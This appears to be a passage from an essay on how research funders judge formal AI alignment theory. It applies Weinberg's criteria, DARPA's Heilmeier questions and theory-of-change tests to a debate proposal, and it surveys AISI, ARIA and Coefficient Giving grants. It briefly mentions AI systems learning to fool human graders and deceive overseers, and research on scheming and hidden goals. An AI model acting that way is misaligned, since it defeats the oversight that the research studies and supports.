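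A survey of people attending a meeting on existential risk in February 2026 is less informative about theory. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 15% of 58 respondents, or about nine people, chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy ranked much higher. Formal theory wasn't a separate option, and someone who thinks technical research is vital but already well funded would have had no reason to choose technical research. Commenters also objected that the guest list overrepresented one cluster of opinion.

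The same survey is more useful on timing. The median date that 59 respondents gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who work on existential risk may expect AGI sooner than other experts. If the respondents are right, a theory that needs another decade will be late even if its reviewers misjudged its relevance.

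## Review criteria and how they become funding decisions

Someone has to turn reviewers' opinions of a programme into a sum of money. People who allocated research budgets in physics, defence and social policy worked out questions for this purpose long before anyone funded AI alignment.

### Weinberg on choosing between sciences

US government spending on research and development grew from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected the growth to end and wanted scientists to be ready to choose between fields. His essay *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) separates internal criteria (how well people do the science) from external criteria (why anyone should do it).

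Weinberg's internal criteria are whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are competent. The external criteria are technological merit (the work serves a worthwhile practical aim), scientific merit (it improves understanding in neighbouring fields) and social merit (it serves human welfare). Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more, because society doesn't owe scientists money for doing something they enjoy and do well.

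He also thought panels of specialists were bad at applying these criteria. Specialists know who the good researchers are, but they share the field's enthusiasms, so "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields, and cited von Neumann's warning about mathematics that has travelled far from its source, which he extended to the empirical sciences. For alignment theory, the neighbours would be people who train, test and secure AI systems.

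Weinberg gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and rated high-energy physics poorly. Victor Weisskopf, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN, objected in *Two Open Letters*, an exchange with Weinberg published in 1964. He accepts the criteria but calls Weinberg's use of them superficial. He argues that relativity had little relevance to most research outside high-energy physics, yet its insight into space and time would have justified enormous effort. Weinberg replies that relativity was cheap and that he does not object to cheap discoveries. He prefers to compare high-energy physics with quantum mechanics. In 1926, he says, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, whereas few scientists in other fields were waiting for results from high-energy physics.

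Based on Weinberg's reply, reviewers can ask who is stuck because a theorem doesn't exist. This would have been a poor test of Turing's 1936 paper, since nobody was trying to build a computer and failing for lack of a universal machine. But reviewers can reasonably ask anyone claiming a similar exception to keep the work's costs low.

The external criteria didn't make Weinberg impartial. He admitted that he was biased towards nuclear energy, his own field, and gave it high marks. He expected that with a tenth of the effort then going into manned space flight, engineers could develop reactors within 10 to 15 years that would use the vast amounts of uranium and thorium in the earth's crust. More than sixty years later, such reactors supply very little of the world's electricity. Perhaps nobody made the effort he asked for, but a reviewer's forecast of a field's practical value can be as biased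 as a judgement of its beauty.

Weinberg also made a large exception for small-scale science done by competent people, which he strongly favoured funding even if it scored zero on every external criterion. Most formal alignment projects would qualify if scale were measured in money. However, he complained that the main resource high-energy physics used up was talented people, who could have done more good elsewhere. By that measure, even a ten-person theory group is not small, because AI safety has so few technical researchers.

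### Heilmeier's questions and the theory-of-change test

George Heilmeier ran DARPA, the US defence research agency, from 1975 to 1977. The agency still uses his eight questions to assess proposed programmes. As DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, applicants have to explain:

1. what they are trying to do, without any jargon
2. how people do it today, and the limits of that
3. what is new in their approach, and why they expect it to succeed
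4. who cares, and what difference success would make
5. what the risks are
6. what it will cost
7. how long it will take
8. what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it is working.

In the 1990s, James Connell and Anne Kubisch wanted to evaluate programmes that tried to improve whole neighbourhoods by changing schools, jobs, services and social networks together. A randomised trial wasn't feasible, so they recommended writing down a theory of change at the start and tracking it. In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach*, they say a good theory must be plausible, doable and testable. Evidence and common sense should suggest that the activities will lead to the outcome, the people and money should be available, and the theory should be specific enough for an evaluator to follow its progress.

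They recommend starting with the long-term outcome and working backward. They found that people easily agreed on the long-term outcome and the first steps, but had trouble with everything in between. When asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, people commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." Formal alignment proposals tend to have the same gap. The next theorem and the hope of safe AI are clear, but the steps between them are vague.

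Connell and Kubisch want people to fill in the middle steps beforehand because evaluators and participants are good at inventing convincing explanations afterwards. They also want several kinds of people to help. If a neighbourhood wants less crime, police may suggest more patrols, planners may suggest tearing down abandoned houses, and residents may name the drug dealers. A complexity theorist asked how to stop AI systems from deceiving their overseers will probably suggest a theorem, so it's worth asking a security engineer too.

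### One proposal under all three tests

Suppose a team asks for £600,000 over two years to extend the theory of debate. It wants to prove that training by debate produces honest answers in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. *Theory*, a page of the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists work of this kind as "asymptotic guarantees". The answers in the table draw on what researchers have found about debate so far.

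| Test | Answer for the debate proposal | How far the answer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg: is the field ripe, and are the people good? | Probably. Other theorists have proved related results | Complexity theorists can judge this, but a theorem nobody needs could also pass |
| Weinberg: technological merit | Developers need a way to train systems on answers people can't check. They can try debate without this proof | Finds a real doubt |
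| Weinberg: scientific merit | High if people who run debate experiments are stuck for want of theory | A funder can ask them |
| Weinberg: social merit | Very high if it prevents a catastrophe | Hardly at all, since every alignment proposal can give this answer |
| DARPA: the aim without jargon | Find out when two arguing AI systems can't fool a judge | Makes it obvious that "in the limit" needs explaining |
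| DARPA: current practice and its limits | People or weaker models grade the answers, and systems learn to fool them | Brings in competing methods, which the other two tests mostly leave out |
| DARPA: mid-term and final exams | The team can't promise a proof by month 12 | Badly, if the exam is a theorem |
| Connell and Kubisch: plausible | Doubtful. Real debaters don't reliably find nearly the best replies | Goes straight to the weak link |
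| Connell and Kubisch: doable | Yes. It mostly needs salaries | Little, because theory is cheap |
| Connell and Kubisch: testable | Partly. The theory could predict which training set-ups resist deception | A lot, if the team states its predictions first |

The most useful criteria are those the funder assesses by consulting somebody outside the team or checking a fact about real systems. The team can address the others by describing its own strengths and intentions.

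DARPA's last question, which asks for midterm and final "exams" to check for success, is the hardest for theory because researchers can't predict when they will make a discovery. Shannon could have answered most of the eight questions about information theory in 1948, but he couldn't have named a date by which engineers would get close to his limit. A team that has to promise a theorem will sensibly choose one it has nearly proved already, or it could now choose one that an AI model can prove in a weekend. The team will pass the exam, but the funder won't have learned whether the work matters.

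A theorist can promise to work on a specific question and report the result, whatever it is. For the debate proposal, the question might be whether the guarantee still holds when debaters' replies fall as far short of the best ones as they do in practice. Either a proof or a counterexample would be informative. Six months of work that produced neither would also be informative, but less so, because the team might have been close.

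All three tests leave gaps. DARPA asks how long the work will take, but none of the tests covers whether that is soon enough. A twelve-year programme can be a good investment in physics but come too late to be worth anything in alignment. None explicitly covers whether the formal problem captures the original worry, and a hurried reviewer could easily assume that it does when judging whether the work is "plausible". The tests also don't mention that success could help people build more dangerous systems, although an honest answer to DARPA's question about risks would include this.

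### What funders ask now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) describes grants of roughly £50,000 to £1 million and lists five criteria for a first application. The proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver. "Actionable" means the proposal has tangible outputs and a path to somebody using them. This is close to link U, the one missing from Open Philanthropy's 2016 questionnaire about MIRI.

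The innovation criterion requires more than incremental improvements to existing work, which may put some of the most useful theory at a disadvantage. A proposal to check whether another group's assumptions hold in real models might score badly on innovation, although the result could determine whether that line of research deserves more money.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Shortlisting eliminated roughly seven in eight applications, largely on the basis of a 500-word problem statement, 500 words on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants can state a concern and a theorem in that space, but they have hardly enough room to defend the steps between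 them.

AISI's staff then helped the shortlisted teams sharpen their theories of change before a separate panel judged them. This probably improved the projects, but it also made a well-written theory of change weaker evidence about the applicants, since the funder had helped write it.

AISI deliberately favoured neglected subjects, several of them mathematical. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as experiments. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said while inviting mathematicians to a conference that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory working on safety. A grant made to bring in such experts can succeed even if the first theorem is useless, provided the person stays and later works on something better. Two of the three projects AISI highlighted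 in its announcement rely heavily on theory. One applies the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, and the other studies a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution.

UK AISI announced that a second round would open in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

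ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research and one of the Alignment Project's backers, made a larger investment in formal methods, budgeting £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme set out to build AI whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the world, so a reviewer has to judge whether that model and the specification are right.

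The largest philanthropic funder used to be much less keen on theory. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, nearly all of them experimental, and warned that three others would face a high bar. Those three included conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Only one area had "theory" in its title. It covered why trained models generalise as they do and how likely they are to scheme, and it was in neither group.

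Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, which was Weinberg's complaint about panels. But its choice of theory is easy to defend, because the theorems about power-seeking left open what goals training produces. In its detailed criteria, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for something similar from research on small, simplified neural networks. Applicants should name the unexplained phenomenon in language models that they want to understand, say why it matters and, ideally, aim to apply what they learn to real language models. A funder could ask the same of theorists who work on idealised agents.

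By 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was giving theorists far more. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, the startup Irving leads, whose AI agents translated a famous theorem of algebraic geometry into Lean. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

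Coefficient Giving approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines to transformative AI as a reason for the speed, and says it wants to generously fund teams it believes in. Belief in a team is one of Weinberg's internal criteria. A Fields Medal is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but researchers at an institute for mathematicians could still end up working on attractive problems that don't bear on the risk. Coefficient Giving may well have considered this, since its trainees write up projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability and interview outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. But 12 days is too short to repeat a review as thorough as the one in 2016.

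None of these funders publishes the share of its money that goes to theory, and their totals are hard to compare. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects from Open Philanthropy in 2024, one-fourteenth of the funder's own broader figure. Published work gives a very rough idea of theory's share. The nine theory agendas in the Shallow Review list 65 papers in total, or 8% of the roughly 800 links in the whole review. Some of those links are duplicates or aren't papers, and a theory paper usually costs less than one that needs a lot of computing.

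The Shallow Review also lists each agenda's theory of change. Its entry for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the approach Google DeepMind's team adopted, says that researchers can quickly build monitoring and control tools with an immediate, measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. Somebody can check that claim within a year or two. By contrast, *Theory* summarises agent foundations as work on building blocks that "might be useful" for plans to align a strong superintelligence. That description is honest, but no result in the next two years would contradict it.

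### The portfolio argument

Funders often justify a project that will probably fail by pointing to the rest of what they fund. If all their other projects depend on one assumption, a project that doesn't depend on it can be worth funding despite its low chance of success.

Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous AI systems will resemble today's language models, and all its current grants depend on this assumption. One more grant of the same kind might raise the chance of success by one percentage point if the assumption is true, so it adds 0.8 points overall. Now suppose a formal theory has a 10% chance of working if the assumption is false, and nothing else would work in that case. Funding the theory adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so it is the better grant if both cost the same.

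Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument for its moonshots, saying that perhaps none of the approaches under discussion will be enough for superintelligent systems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* makes another version, saying that AISI concentrated on areas the field "currently underrates".

But almost any strange proposal has assumptions that differ from everyone else's. In the example, the theory is worth 2 points because the funder gave its assumption a 20% chance. At 1%, it would add only 0.1 points, less than the ordinary grant. So an applicant who appeals to the portfolio has to say which situation the work is for and why that situation is reasonably likely. The case for agent foundations has become weaker in this respect since Dewey made his estimate.

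Two approaches with unrelated mathematics can also differ less than they seem to, because both may need fifteen years and a developer willing to redesign its systems.

A related idea, hits-based giving, accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. EA Funds expects most grants from its new transformative AI fund to yield little or nothing, and the occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. This is sensible for early research, but it makes the funder's judgement hard to check. If each of 20 grants has an independent 5% chance of a great success, there is a 36% chance that none achieves one, so even if all 20 fell short, that would be only weak evidence that the estimates were wrong. The funder may also never find out whether a theorem helped to prevent a catastrophe.

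The argument is best used to justify setting aside a fixed part of the budget for which unusual proposals compete with one another. Otherwise, every applicant with an unusual proposal can claim that it is the exception the portfolio needs.

### A staged grant, worked through

A funder has options besides paying for a whole programme or rejecting it. Suppose a programme costs 10 units and has a 10% chance of helping, and would be worth 60 units if it did. Paying for the whole programme has an expected value of 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4, so the funder should not do that.

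Now suppose a test costs 1 unit. It comes out well 80% of the time if the programme would help and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. The chance of a good result is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

and after a good result the chance that the programme helps is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. Paying for the programme is then worth 0.31 × 60 − 10, or about 8.5. After a bad result the chance falls to about 3% and the funder stops. The whole plan is worth 0.26 × 8.5 − 1, or about +1.2. The test has turned a programme that wasn't worth funding into one that is worth starting.

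The gain is small, and it depends on several conditions:

| What the funder does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Funds the programme outright | −4 |
| Tests first and continues only after a good result | +1.2 |
| Uses a test that a third of useless programmes would pass | 0 |
| Uses a test that useful and useless programmes pass equally often | −1 |
| Uses the good test but loses a quarter of the benefit by waiting for it | 0 |
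| Pays for the good test but funds the programme whatever the result | −5 |

With these numbers, failing useless programmes matters more than passing useful ones. Cutting the pass rate of useless programmes from 20% to 10% adds 0.9 to the value of the plan, while raising the pass rate of useful ones from 80% to 90% adds only 0.5. This is because the funder initially expects most such programmes to be useless, so most of its mistakes would come from continuing with them.

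Proving a hard theorem is now a poor test of whether a research programme is useful. If 90% of useful programmes and 80% of useless ones can do it with AI's help, a proof raises the chance that the programme is useful from 10% to only 11%. The funder needs at least a 17% chance to justify spending 10 for a possible benefit of 60, so it would stop funding the programme whether or not the theorem was proved, and the money spent on the test would be wasted.

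The best choice also depends on the starting estimate of the programme's chance of helping. With the original test, testing first is best when that chance is between about 7% and 39%. Below that range the funder should do nothing, and above it the test isn't worth its price. Dewey's 10% for MIRI's mature theory would fall inside the range, but the theory probably won't mature in time. Allowing for that leaves 3%, which would be too low to justify testing unless success was worth much more than 60.

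Coefficient Giving argues against staging on the grounds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. When it has high conviction, it prefers to commit a large sum from the start. That is consistent with the example if high conviction means a chance of success above about 39%, at least where success is worth only six times the cost. Few people have claimed a chance that high for any particular piece of formal alignment theory. Delay is still a real problem, though, and a good reason to prefer a test that takes months rather than years.

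Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in stages, with a grant in 2016 and a larger one in 2017. An enthusiastic review of MIRI's work led to the larger grant, but that review was better evidence of the work's quality than of its relevance. Useful and useless programmes might have received such reviews at fairly similar rates.

### What the first grant should buy

The first grant should fund a test of the weakest link in the theory of change, one that a useless programme would probably fail. The funder and the researchers should write down beforehand which results would end the funding. Connell and Kubisch's warning about convincing explanations applies to both, since the funder will also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

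The debate proposal is weakest on whether real debaters come close enough to meeting the theorem's assumptions. A six-month grant could pay a theorist and an engineer to measure how far trained debaters fall short of the best replies, then work out what the theorem still guarantees given that shortfall. If it guarantees nothing, the programme stops, or the team comes back with a different theorem. If it still guarantees something, the team uses that to predict which of several training set-ups will keep the judge accurate, and records the prediction before anyone runs them. This is a much harder test than another proof in the limit, and the team doesn't have to promise when a discovery will arrive.

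Milestone payments alone don't keep research relevant to the risk. UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. This protects public money against people who do no work, but a team can deliver every report on time while its subject drifts away from the risk. The decision to continue funding should depend on the test, but ordinary salaries shouldn't depend on good results each month, or researchers will choose questions they know they can answer.

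Some theories make no claim about current systems, so they can't be tested by a measurement of this kind. For these, the first grant could pay outsiders to look for flaws in the formalisation, with AI models helping them search for counterexamples. This test is weaker, because a definition can survive it and still be irrelevant, but many useless programmes would fail it.

If the researchers can't suggest any affordable result that would count against their programme, a first grant can't test it, even if the agreement calls the grant a test. The funder can still support them from the money it has set aside for unlikely ideas, but it should expect to know little more at renewal than it does now, and keep the grant small enough that this doesn't matter.
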